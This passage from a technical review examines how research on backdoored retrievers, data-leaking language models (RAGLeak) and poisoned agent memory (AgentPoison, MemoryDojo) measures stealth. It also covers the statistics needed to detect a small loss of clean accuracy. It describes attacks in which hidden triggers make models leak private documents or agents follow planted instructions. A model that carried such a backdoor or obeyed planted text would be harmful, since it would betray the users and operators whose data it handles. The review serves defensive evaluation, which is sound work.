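F1 fell by between 13.9 and 34.7 points on the questions that already contained the word. With E5 on HotpotQA, the share of exactly correct answers dropped from 43.3% to 12.2%. The sample is small, so the exact size of each fall is uncertain, but all four falls are many times larger than the changes on questions without the word.

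A "clean" set that contains only trigger-free questions therefore misses the harm to ordinary users who happen to use the trigger word. Results on such a set show how the system performs when the word is absent, but not whether ordinary performance is intact overall. A sample of real questions, with none removed for containing the trigger, would include these users too.

The harm might barely show even in that sample. The trigger word appears in 0.8% of TriviaQA questions. With E5, F1 falls by 15.8 points on those questions, which would lower overall F1 by only 0.13 points. The word appears in 3.0% of questions in MuSiQue, another dataset that requires several steps of reasoning, where a fall as large as E5's on HotpotQA would lower overall F1 by about one point. Researchers who know the trigger can avoid this dilution by reporting results separately for questions that naturally contain it,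 but an operator doesn't know the trigger and so can't separate them.

Another attack in *Backdoor in the Loop* makes the retriever return one existing document, an irrelevant article about an Italian cathedral. With the trigger, this article ranked in the top three in every round of search for at least 99.8% of questions. On clean questions, F1 fell by 0.3 to 2.4 points in all four combinations of dataset and retriever, and the average number of searches per question rose by 0.04 to 0.10.

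The article's retrieval rate is a clearer sign that the effect spills over to clean questions. Before the attack, the article never appeared in the top three results for these questions, but afterwards it appeared at least once for 1.8% to 2.7% of them. The backdoor may respond to questions similar to triggered ones, or the agent may add the trigger word to its own search query when the user hasn't typed it. In the second case, removing every question that contains the word would still not exclude the trigger.

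The trigger also kept working after ordinary further training of the compromised retrievers. After five epochs on 27,500 clean pairs, F1 on HotpotQA was 55.5 without the trigger and 25.5 with it. The gap was about as wide when the researchers removed the smallest 30% of weights in most layers before such training. The two-part objective may explain this. The retriever already does well on clean pairs, so further training on them should change its weights little. Few clean pairs contain the trigger, so this training rarely penalises the retriever's response to it.

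### A language model that discloses its documents

An attacker who compromises the language model can leave retrieval unchanged. In *RAGLeak*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a model that discloses private documents, such as medical records or company emails. The attacker publishes a fine-tuned language model, and the victim connects it to a retriever and a collection that the attacker has never seen. The attacker later sends the system a query containing a trigger emoji, and the model writes out the retrieved documents in a coded form, which the attacker decodes.

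The clean training examples pair a query and its retrieved context with a normal answer, while in the triggered examples the desired output is the context in encoded form. Chen and colleagues tested three models of about three billion parameters on medical dialogues, emails and programming code, with 2,000 test examples from each dataset.

They measured ordinary performance by comparing the answers to clean queries with reference answers. For the medical and email data they used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words through their embeddings. The score changed by at most 0.02 on the medical data and 0.01 on the emails. For code they used CodeBLEU, which compares both the text and the structure of programs, and the score changed by at most 0.03. Both scores measure resemblance to the reference answers, so a change of 0.02 does not mean that two more answers in every hundred were wrong.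 The test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform on other subjects.

The attack success rate ranged from 58% to 100%. Chen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the overlap between the recovered text and the retrieved documents exceeded 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On programming code, 40% to 44% of outputs from models without a backdoor also passed this test, presumably because a useful answer often resembles the retrieved code. With the backdoor, 86% to 88% passed, an increase of 43 to 46 percentage points. On the medical data, at most 1% passed without a backdoor, so the attack accounted for nearly all of the 91% to 100% measured with one.

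Chen and colleagues also varied the share of triggered examples in the training data, which shows the effect of the weight in practice. Most of the gain in attack success came by a share of 20% to 40%. Above 40%, success improved only modestly while ordinary performance declined. They chose 40%, a much higher share than in the retriever attacks, probably because the language model has to learn to write long texts in code, whereas a retriever only has to learn which documents to prefer.

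Model size may also affect how much the attack reduces ordinary performance. The attack lowered CodeBLEU by 0.04 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters but did not change it in a model from the same family with seven billion. The larger model also leaked more on the emails and the programming code. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect larger models to be safer.

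Accidental activation would work against this attacker. If a patient ended a question with the same emoji, the system might reply with a page of coded text that was obviously not medical advice. Because the attacker sends the triggered queries, the trigger doesn't need to be something other people use. If it were rare enough, ordinary users could keep receiving normal answers while the system leaked the documents used to produce them. Measuring answer quality would not detect that leak, even if the test covered every ordinary query.

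The backdoor largely survived when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on clean data. On the medical data, attack success fell by at most two percentage points and stayed between 89% and 100%. On the emails and programming code, it stayed between 54% and 86%. In some cases, the recovered text became less complete. For the Qwen model on programming code, the average overlap between the recovered text and the retrieved documents fell from 0.87 to 0.60.

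For the Llama model on programming code, the clean fine-tuning, which an operator might use as a precaution, reduced ordinary performance more than it weakened the backdoor. CodeBLEU fell by 0.11, to 0.81, while attack success fell from 88% to 86%.

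## What question-answering and generation benchmarks reveal and miss

Most claims that an attack leaves ordinary performance intact are based on results from a few public question sets. Wrong answers to these questions are easy to count, but the sets leave out much of what people ask a RAG system to do.

### Four common question sets

| Dataset | Questions | Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 91,535 searches typed into Google | 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia |
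| HotpotQA | 97,852 questions that need facts from more than one text | 5.2 million texts from Wikipedia |
| MS MARCO | 909,824 searches typed into Bing | 8.8 million texts from web pages |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning | 10,000 Wikipedia passages in AgentPoison's test |

The figures for the first three come from the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. One item in Natural Questions asks how many episodes are in the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire*. A HotpotQA question might ask which of two magazines appeared first, so the system has to find two dates. A StrategyQA question might ask whether Aristotle could have used a laptop, without mentioning when he lived or when laptops were invented.

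*Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the *Chicago Fire* question as an example target. The correct answer is 23 and the attacker's answer is 24. A program can search each response for both numbers, so a single run gives accuracy and ASR. Checking thousands of clean queries this way takes almost no human work.

Yes-or-no answers are even easier to score, but they make damage harder to see because an agent that ignored its documents and guessed would still be right about half the time. In AgentPoison's StrategyQA test with GPT-3.5, accuracy without an attack was 66.7%, so losing all useful retrieval might lower it by only about 17 points.

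Two tests with the same questions can also use very different document collections. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Retrieval for Long-Document RAG* (2026) uses only the Wikipedia documents that contain evidence for its questions, plus 10,000 random ones. This gives 14,274 documents for Natural Questions and 20,519 for HotpotQA. This is reasonable for comparing retrieval methods, but a clean-accuracy loss measured on such a small collection may differ from the loss on one with 2.7 million texts.

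### Answers without a single correct version

Many RAG systems write summaries, advice or code, for which there are many acceptable outputs. Researchers usually score these outputs by how closely they resemble a reference, or by whether they pass a test.

Overlap scores such as token F1 can miss a reversed recommendation. Suppose the reference summary is "The panel recommends starting the drug before surgery". A poisoned system writes "The panel recommends stopping the drug before surgery", which shares seven of eight words with the reference and scores 0.88. The correct paraphrase "Patients should begin taking the medicine ahead of their operation" shares only the word "the" and scores 0.11. An attack that reversed every recommendation in this way would barely lower the average score.

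Semantic similarity scores such as BERTScore treat paraphrases more fairly, but they reduce a whole answer to one number. If a 200-word answer about a medicine omits one sentence warning people with kidney disease not to take it, the rest of the answer still closely matches the reference, so the score may fall no more than it would for a harmless difference in style.

Some of these scores barely change even when retrieval is removed entirely. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) compares answers with and without retrieval, using three automatic quality scores labelled E5, CE and NLI. E5 is the name of an embedding model, and NLI usually refers to models that judge whether one text implies another. On a version of Natural Questions, adding keyword retrieval to a Falcon model raised the E5 score only from 0.786 to 0.796, while the CE score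 rose from 0.221 to 0.284 and the NLI score from 0.309 to 0.387. If removing retrieval lowers the E5 score by only 0.01, an attack that lowers it by less could still have seriously damaged retrieval.

The scores can also move in opposite directions. With a Llama model on the same questions, retrieval slightly raised the E5 and CE scores but lowered the NLI score from 0.439 to 0.329. A researcher who reported only one score could conclude that retrieval helped or that it did harm, depending on the score chosen.

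For code, functional tests run the program and compare its output with the expected result. They catch many errors that overlap scores miss, but a function can pass them and still be insecure. For example, a function that opens files from a user's upload folder may return the right contents for every file name in the tests, yet also accept a name that points outside the folder and so expose other people's files. A test would detect this only if its author had included such a name.

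In the VenomRACG study of compromised code retrievers, Li and colleagues used CrystalBLEU, an overlap measure that gives less weight to common syntax, to score the code written for clean queries. With GPT-4o, the score was 0.276 without an attack and between 0.297 and 0.312 for the three main compromised retrievers. With DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.462 without an attack and between 0.433 and 0.502 with one. They describe the measure as reflecting functional consistency, but CrystalBLEU is computed without running the code and the study included no functional tests, so the scores do not show how many programs worked.

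They also counted vulnerabilities only for queries that contained the attacked word, so none of their measures would have shown an increase in insecure code for other programmers. To rule that out, they would need to run the same security check on the clean queries.

The usual measure for agents is task completion, meaning whether the agent reached the user's goal. This misses anything else the agent did, such as sending money to the attacker after paying a bill correctly. In one test from MemoryDojo, the 2026 benchmark of poisoned agent memories, agents using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a memory system called Memora completed 576 of 802 tasks (71.8%). They also did what the attacker wanted on 275 of the 709 tasks that followed the poisoning (38.8%). These counts add up to 851, which is 49 more than the number of tasks, so agents must have done both on at least 49 tasks, all of which the task-completion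 rate counts as successes.

### What the model knows without retrieval

In the *Chicago Fire* example, the retriever's top-ranked passage from the original collection was a note about television ratings that did not give the number of episodes. If the system still answered 23, the number would have to come from a lower-ranked passage or from the language model's training.

Clean accuracy can understate damage to retrieval, because a model that already knows an answer can give it even when an attack has ruined the retrieved documents. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly on its own and 850 with retrieval, including the same 700. An attack then makes retrieval useless for 100 typical questions. If the model falls back on its own knowledge, it still answers about 70 of these correctly, compared with 85 before. Overall accuracy falls only from 85% to about 83.5%, although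 retrieval has failed for 10% of the questions.

Researchers can expose this by asking the same questions with retrieval switched off, in a closed-book test. If closed-book accuracy is close to accuracy with retrieval, the benchmark has little power to detect damaged retrieval. They can then repeat the comparison on only the questions the model failed unaided. In the example, the system answered 150 of these 300 questions correctly with intact retrieval and would answer about 135 correctly under attack. Accuracy therefore falls from 50% to 45%, a drop more than three times as large as on the full set.

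Recent closed-book results vary widely with the questions. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested five models on 700 multiple-choice exam questions. Without retrieval, accuracy ranged from 42.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 86.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. With correct documents, it was between 98.6% and 100%. Each question has four options, so guessing inflates the closed-book figures. A model that knew 82% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 86.7%. The models have also probably seen the questions in training, because they come from MMLU, a well-known public test.

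*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) found that a model answered 83.7% of questions about well-known subjects correctly without retrieval, about six points more than with clean retrieval. When the retriever missed the relevant text, the model declined to answer questions it could answer without retrieval, such as which team the American footballer Colin Kaepernick played for. Su and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect in older models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5, which scored worse with the single best-matching passage from the original collection than with no passage.

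Damage to retrieval is particularly easy to miss with Wikipedia questions, because the model may already know the answers. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) tested the model without retrieval and found that it could still supply most of the system's correct answers on KILT, a group of benchmarks based on Wikipedia. It could supply almost none on LOONG, which includes questions about figures in financial documents, or on BrowseComp+, a set of difficult search questions. Unchanged accuracy on questions like these would be better evidence that poisoning had left retrieval intact.

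Some benchmark builders remove questions that models can answer without the source files. *RECON* (2026), a test of agent memory, tested GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on all 1,604 of its questions without the relevant files. It dropped the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of the three models answered correctly, but kept those that only one answered correctly.

Using recent events does not completely solve the problem either. *DeclineCraft* (2026) includes questions whose answers come from web pages published after some models' training data ends. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B answered 19.8% of them correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 15.5%. Those pages could not have been in GPT-OSS 120B's training data, so it presumably guessed or worked out answers from older facts.

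Removing questions the model can answer without retrieval also makes the test harder. *PAIRS* (2025) found that these questions are easier than the rest even when the system uses retrieval. Accuracy will therefore be lower with or without an attack, and only the difference between the attacked and unattacked systems is informative.

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) uses the opposite filter to examine whether misleading documents override the model's knowledge. It keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without retrieval, so a wrong answer can't be due to ignorance. But these questions are poorly suited to checking whether an attack has damaged clean retrieval, because the model can answer them without the documents.

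The wording of the prompt also affects the closed-book control. *In RAG We Trust?* normally instructs the model to answer only from the documents, but its closed-book test had no documents, so it used a different instruction. With the normal instruction and three true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. In a system this strict, damaged retrieval would show up as refusals, because the model would not answer from its own knowledge instead. *From Crawled to Published* found that just removing the documents can understate what a model knows, because the model may decline to state an answer outright, so it also asked for the model's best guess.

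### Test questions and real traffic

Researchers often draw target and clean queries at random from the same dataset, so the clean sample rarely includes questions close to a target. Measuring clean accuracy separately on such questions would partly show whether the attack harms them.

Inserting triggers can also produce odd questions. When Zhang and colleagues added triggers to ordinary queries, the unattacked system frequently replied that it didn't know. They excluded these queries, leaving only those the system could answer despite the inserted words. Results might differ for questions in which a user writes the trigger naturally.

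Most tests also use one question at a time. Zhang and colleagues simulated conversations, but they built them by splitting target queries into smaller questions and scored only the final turn.

Rewriting each question before the search weakened the attacks in that test, but it could also expose clean queries to them. Suppose a politician's name is the trigger. A user asks about her career and then, "What does she think about taxes?" The second question doesn't contain the name, so a single-turn benchmark would count it as clean. But the system may rewrite it to include the name and retrieve the planted document. Running whole conversations on clean topics, with and without the attack, would measure how often this happens.

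Question-answering datasets also contain mostly answerable questions, but users often ask things that a collection can't answer. *DeclineCraft* tests models on such questions and distinguishes abstaining from denying the question's premise. Across the models tested, premise denials made up 32.4% of responses to unanswerable questions without retrieval, 13.8% with a single search and 17.5% with repeated searches. Retrieval therefore changes how a system declines. An attack could make a system invent answers where it used to decline, without changing its accuracy on Natural Questions.

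### Collections that already contain errors

A typical stealth test starts with a collection that researchers treat as clean, but real collections contain outdated pages, typos and conflicting statements even before an attack. The *RAGSTRESS* benchmark measures how well five systems handle such faults.

Yang, Ma and Du turned 14,042 exam questions into short reference articles, each stating the correct answer. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote 12 faulty versions of each article, covering four kinds of fault at three levels of severity. A factual corruption replaces the correct answer with a wrong one. A contradiction keeps the correct answer but adds a claim that another answer is correct. The other two kinds are numerical errors and added off-topic sentences.

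All 182,546 documents are in one index, and a filter controls which versions the retriever can return. The researchers tested the system on 700 questions with no retrieval, with only clean articles, with all versions mixed, and with each of the 12 faulty versions separately. When the system used retrieval, it always retrieved five documents. The table gives accuracy, averaged over the three levels of severity for the two most harmful faults.

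| Model | No retrieval | Clean | Mixed | Factual corruption | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 95.0% | 74.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 82.4% | 52.2% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 91.3% | 50.4% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 81.6% | 29.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 74.7% | 27.2% | 31.7% |

With clean articles, the five models score within 1.4 points of each other, so a clean benchmark would give an operator no reason to prefer one. With factually corrupted articles, the gap between the best and worst is 47.5 points. Closed-book accuracy is also a poor predictor of robustness to corruption, since Qwen3-32B answers more questions correctly without documents than Claude Opus 4.6 but follows false documents far more often. All five models did worse with factually corrupted articles than with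 no documents.

These differences also affect how visible an attack would be. If factual corruption reached 1% of queries, overall accuracy would drop by 0.25 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.70 points with Qwen3-32B. An operator could easily miss either drop.

The milder faults did much less harm. Errors in numbers lowered scores by between 3.5 and 10 points on average, and off-topic sentences lowered them by at most 4.6 points. The second result does not show that irrelevant documents are harmless, because the off-topic sentences were added to an article that still stated the correct answer. *In RAG We Trust?* used passages that did not contain the answer, and every response was a refusal.

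About 79% of the documents retrieved from the mixed collection were faulty, yet every model did much better than with factual corruption alone. Yang, Ma and Du conclude that a mixed collection should not stand in for the worst case. The models did better partly because seven of the 13 versions of each article still support only the correct answer: the clean one, the three with number errors and the three with off-topic sentences.

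More severe faults were not always more harmful. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55.7% with subtle contradictions, 41.1% with moderate ones and 56.1% with obvious ones. Claude 3 Haiku was instructed to write contradictions at each level, and no human readers checked the levels, so this pattern may partly reflect how that model writes.

*RAGSTRESS* is best used to estimate how far accuracy falls on the queries that a false document reaches. It doesn't measure stealth, because when the filter selects a faulty version, it does so for every question, leaving no clean queries. The faults also don't come from an attacker, and the articles state their answers more plainly than most real documents do.

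### Agent memory over successive tasks

MemoryDojo tests agents as their poisoned memory grows. Yang and colleagues, who are not the group behind *RAGSTRESS*, built 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. Of these, 93 sequences stay within one area and 31 alternate between areas. The remaining 31 repeat the alternating tasks, but start with about 48 earlier conversations already in the agent's memory.

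In most tests, the harmful instruction appears in the first task. The table gives the share of later tasks on which the agent followed that instruction, and the share of sequences in which it did so at least once. The agents used GPT-5.6-Luna on alternating tasks, with and without the earlier conversations.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected: empty memory | Later tasks affected: earlier conversations | Sequences affected: empty memory | Sequences affected: earlier conversations |
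|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0% | 37.9% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60.5% | 45.2% |

Letta would rank as the most affected by share of tasks in a test with an empty memory, but would show no effect in a test with a fuller one. Yang and colleagues suggest that Letta's existing memories influenced which new information it kept in the part of memory that the agent always sees. With Memora, the agent followed the instruction on only about one later task in 19, but at least once in nearly half of the sequences, so a short test could easily miss behaviour that a regular user would eventually encounter.

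The alternating tasks also show how far an attack spreads beyond its intended area. With an empty memory, an instruction aimed at one area entered the agent's context on 7.6% to 71.2% of tasks in other areas, depending on the memory system. The agent followed it on at most 6.4% of those tasks, perhaps because it was less relevant there, as Yang and colleagues suggest. Counting only harmful actions would therefore miss how often the poisoned material was present.

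Task completion was a poor guide to how many later tasks an attack affected. In task sequences confined to one area, the researchers compared an ordinary harmful instruction with one they had refined for each memory system. With Letta, refinement raised the share of later tasks affected from 15.3% to 46.3%, and task completion fell from 69.5% to 53.7%. With Memora, refinement raised both the share affected, from 20.4% to 29.8%, and task completion, from 65.7% to 74.2%.

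After the sequences with earlier conversations, the researchers asked about something the user had said before the poisoning, an ordinary use of memory that the tasks don't cover. Compared with unpoisoned runs, agents completed only slightly fewer tasks on average, but they answered the memory question correctly less often with A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0. The change was not significant with Letta or Memora. An operator who checked only task completion would have missed most of this harm.

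## How small a loss of clean accuracy a test can detect

A system's measured accuracy depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. A system that answers 80% of all ordinary questions correctly might get 76 right in one random sample of 100 and 85 in the next, with no change to the system. A test can detect a loss of clean accuracy only if the loss stands out from this variation, and many of the losses papers report for attacks are too small to do so.

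Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the size of this variation:

standard error = √(a × (1 − a) / n)

Here a is the measured accuracy and n is the number of questions. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of a, and about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the interval is ±7.8 points with 100 questions, ±2.5 points with 1,000 and ±0.8 points with 10,000.

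The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If many of them concern the same text, a system that misreads the text may get all of them wrong, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. In one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for this, three times the 0.44 that the simple formula gives. The same problem arises when researchers test an attack on several paraphrases of each question. Five paraphrases of each of 100 questions give 500 answers, but they carry less information than answers to 500 unrelated questions.

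### Running the same questions twice

To measure a loss, researchers need two scores, one with the attack and one without, and both have sampling error. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a loss that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no loss. The number of questions they need is then about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

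where δ is the true loss and V measures how much the scores vary from question to question. If the two systems answer separate random samples, V = a(1 − a) + b(1 − b), where a and b are the accuracies before and after the attack. If both systems answer the same questions, V = d − δ², where d is the share of questions whose score changes in either direction. The second value is usually much smaller because a question that is hard for one system is generally hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out.

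The table gives the number of questions needed when accuracy before the attack is 80%. When the systems are tested on separate samples, each must answer that many questions.

| True loss | Separate samples | Same questions, 3% of scores change | Same questions, 10% of scores change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6,500 | 580 | 1,950 |
| 1 point | 25,600 | 2,350 | 7,800 |
| 0.5 points | 101,000 | 9,400 | 31,400 |

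Detecting a loss half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. Using the same questions before and after poisoning saves a lot of work, but readers can't check the result unless the paper reports how many scores rose and how many fell.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend a test that uses only those changes and ignores questions that both systems got right or both got wrong. If the attack does no harm, each remaining question is as likely to have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong, like the toss of a fair coin. In the invented example above, attack A turned three of 1,000 right answers wrong and corrected none. A fair coin tossed three times lands heads every time with a probability of one in eight, so this result would not count as significant. Attack B turned 100 right answers wrong and corrected 20, which would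 almost never happen by chance.

Five changes, all for the worse, are the fewest that can bring the probability below 5% (to 1/32, or about 3%). With 100 test questions, a loss smaller than five percentage points therefore cannot be significant.

An overall test can also miss a loss confined to one kind of question. Kübler and colleagues compared a compressed version of a Llama model with the original on six groups of tasks. Overall accuracy fell by 0.11 points, and chance would produce a fall at least that large about 21% of the time. But a second test, which looks for the largest fall in any one group and corrects for checking all six, gave a probability of 1.4%. For a poisoned system, the groups could be subjects, such as medicine and sport.

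### Answers that change without an attack

Scores on individual questions can change even when nobody has altered the system. Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice on 25,282 questions, using the setting meant to make its answers repeatable, and the score changed on 1.3% of the questions. Running the model on different software or hardware raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic caused the changes. Overall accuracy differed by at most 0.14 points because gains and losses nearly cancelled.

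The 3% in the table above is therefore close to what a test may find with no attack. Agents that search several times, or models that choose their words partly at random, could have much higher rates. Researchers can measure the rate for their own system by running it twice without the attack. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind, which it calls a null test. The researcher applies the whole procedure to two samples from the same model and should find no difference.

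Asking each question several times and averaging the scores also reduces this part of the noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats would help little, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 198 questions.

With enough questions, a test can detect very small losses. Kübler and colleagues tested a compressed model with 70 billion parameters on about 20,000 questions and found a statistically significant fall of 0.3 points. The score changed on 4.2% of the questions.

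They also suggest dropping questions whose score rarely changes, since these lengthen the test without adding evidence. Of 12,032 questions in one benchmark, 5,604 never changed score in ten runs with some randomness added. Dropping them works for compression, which mostly disturbs answers the model was unsure about. It could be a mistake in a test for poisoning, because a planted document may also change stable answers.

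### Zero changes in 1,000 questions

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty for corpus poisoning by counting the clean queries that retrieve a planted document. That number is zero in an unpoisoned collection, so there are no ordinary fluctuations to subtract.

Even a count of zero leaves some uncertainty. If an attack affected 0.3% of clean queries, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 5% of the time:

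(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05

A researcher who finds no affected answers in 1,000 can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of questions tested, so finding no affected answers in 10,000 would lower it to about 0.03%.

This applies to PoisonedRAG's black-box attack. Zou and colleagues found that three of 1,000 non-target questions retrieved a planted document, and none of the answers were affected. That count is consistent with a true retrieval rate between 0.06% and 0.87%, so by the retrieval bound, the attack could hardly have reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.87 points on questions of that kind. Ruling out a loss of that size by comparing accuracies would probably have taken several thousand questions.

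The interval treats the 1,000 questions as independent, but they came in ten batches of 100. If each batch used a different set of planted documents, the experiment tested only ten sets, and another set might affect more questions than any of those ten.

### "No significant difference" and "no difference"

Authors often write that an attack has no significant effect on clean accuracy. With 100 questions, that would be true of almost any attack, including one that spoils 4% of answers. To support a claim of harmlessness, researchers have to assume a meaningful loss until the data rule it out.

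An equivalence test checks whether any change in clean accuracy is too small to matter. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual version, called two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. One test must then reject a loss as large as the margin, and the other must reject a gain of that size. If each test has a 5% error rate, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the change to lie within the margin.

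Suppose the equivalence margin is one point. In a test with 250 questions, an attack spoils four answers and corrects three, a loss of 0.4 points. The 90% interval runs from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 1.3, so the test shows neither a significant loss nor equivalence. In a second test with 10,000 questions, an attack spoils 180 answers and corrects 120, a loss of 0.6 points with a 90% interval from 0.3 to 0.9. This loss is significant, but the test also shows equivalence because the whole interval is within the margin. The evidence that the loss is small is much stronger for the second attack, even though its measured loss is larger.

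Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many questions such a test needs. His subject is compression, where developers make a claim similar to an attacker's, that they have changed a model and lost almost nothing. The formula assumes a true difference of zero and aims for 80% power, but for the two-sided test it gives only 60%, because the interval can cross the margin at either end. Correcting this gives

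n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / margin²

With a margin of one point and 3% of scores changing, the test needs about 2,570 questions. Singh's original formula, which uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, gives 1,855, the right number for ruling out only a loss. If the attack lowers accuracy by half a point, ruling out a loss of one point takes four times as many questions, because the true loss is then half as far from the margin.

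Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. None stated a margin in advance. In his own experiment, two compressed versions of one model had average scores within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems, but they scored differently on 17.7% of the problems. Claims that an attack is stealthy can have the same weakness when they rely on two nearly equal averages.

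The choice of margin can decide the result. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, uses a margin of ten points. Four of its 12 models had significant differences between the languages, of up to 4.8 points, but all counted as equivalent. A ten-point margin would be useless for testing whether a poisoning attack is stealthy, since few operators would overlook a loss of nine points. The translation study used a margin of three points on a 100-point scale and justified this partly by comparing it with the usual disagreement between human raters.

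Researchers should also choose the margin before they see the results. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, a reviewer suggested a margin of seven points after the main results were known. All five differences fell within that margin, but the paper labels the analysis exploratory because anyone who has seen the data can pick a margin that fits.

An attack could keep clean accuracy equivalent within one percentage point and still ruin nearly every answer to about 1.3% of queries.

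### AgentPoison's average loss

AgentPoison's claim to stealth depends on a small average loss of accuracy, which Chen and colleagues report as 0.74%. The changes below, in percentage points, are the accuracy with the attack minus the accuracy without it for each of the 12 combinations in their main results table. The "matching" retriever was trained to tell matching texts from non-matching ones, and the "joint" retriever was trained together with a language model.

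| Agent | GPT-3.5, matching | GPT-3.5, joint | Llama 3, matching | Llama 3, joint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | −0.5 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.35 |
| StrategyQA | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 | −1.75 |
| Health records | −0.1 | +3.2 | +3.3 | +1.6 | +2.00 |

The average of all 12 changes is −0.03 points. The seven falls add up to 8.9 points, and dividing that by 12 gives the published figure of 0.74, which therefore counts the four gains as zero.

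This makes the attack look slightly more harmful than the full average does, so the choice did not favor Chen and colleagues' own result. But counting gains as zero would produce an average loss from random variation alone. The 12 changes have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. If the attack had no effect and chance produced changes with that spread, the average loss would be about 0.8 points. The reported 0.74 is therefore no evidence of a real loss.

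The average change of −0.03 points is weak evidence for the abstract's claim that the loss is below one point. Treating the 12 changes as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±1.3 points, but they are probably not independent, since the four results for each agent presumably come from the same test requests. A cruder calculation that treats each agent's average as a single observation widens the interval to ±4.7 points. The average is also near zero only because a gain on health records offsets a loss on StrategyQA, and an operator of a question-answering system gets no benefit from that gain.

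The tests were small, with 100 to 250 requests per agent. For GPT-3.5 with the matching retriever and no attack, the simple formula gives 95% intervals for accuracy of ±3.4 points for driving, ±6.1 for StrategyQA and ±8.7 for health records. The largest fall was four points on StrategyQA, a net loss of about nine answers out of 229. Under the coin-toss test, this fall would be significant only if no more than about 23 answers had changed in total, and the table doesn't include that total.

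The number of test requests is somewhat uncertain. None of the four StrategyQA accuracies measured without an attack corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 229. The health-records agent with Llama 3 has 12 clean accuracies, covering five attacks and the unattacked system, and 11 of them match fractions of 61 (for instance, 23/61 is 37.7%). Chen and colleagues may have averaged several runs or used fewer requests in some tests. If that agent was tested on only 61 requests, one answer changes its accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

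Another row of the table suggests how large the noise is. Health-record accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.2% under GCG, an attack with no evident reason to improve the agent. This 6.5-point gain is larger than any change in AgentPoison's own results, yet it is less than one standard error if we treat the two scores as independent samples of 100.

Chen and colleagues use an informal margin, highlighting clean accuracies within 1% of the unattacked figure. Seven of AgentPoison's 12 results meet it. But they apply the margin to the measured difference without a confidence interval, and tests this small can't reliably distinguish no loss from a loss of two points. Making many comparisons also increases the chance of a false positive. If the attack had no effect and the 12 tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 46%. Software such as *evalci*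 (2026), a library for comparing language models, can correct for this.

The comparison between AgentPoison and the corpus-poisoning baseline still stands. The baseline lowered clean accuracy in all 12 combinations, which would be very unlikely if it did no harm, even allowing for some overlap between the tests.

### Intervals and repeated runs in other attack papers

The main tables in *Backdoor in the Loop* also give no intervals for clean accuracy, but the tests are larger, with 1,000 questions per dataset. The share of exactly correct answers to clean questions fell most in the attack that promotes a single article, from 47.2% to 44.6% with the E5 retriever on HotpotQA. This net loss of 26 answers in 1,000 is significant if fewer than about 170 scores changed and probably not otherwise. Readers would need the results for each question to know how many changed.

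The same tables show why the baseline has to come from the same experiment. The original E5 retriever answered 47.2% of HotpotQA questions correctly in that test but 43.4% in the test of the main attack. For Contriever, the figures were 45.0% and 39.6%. The two tests may have used different questions or settings. Both gaps are larger than any loss on clean questions in the paper, so comparing an attacked retriever with the wrong baseline could hide real damage or show damage that didn't occur.

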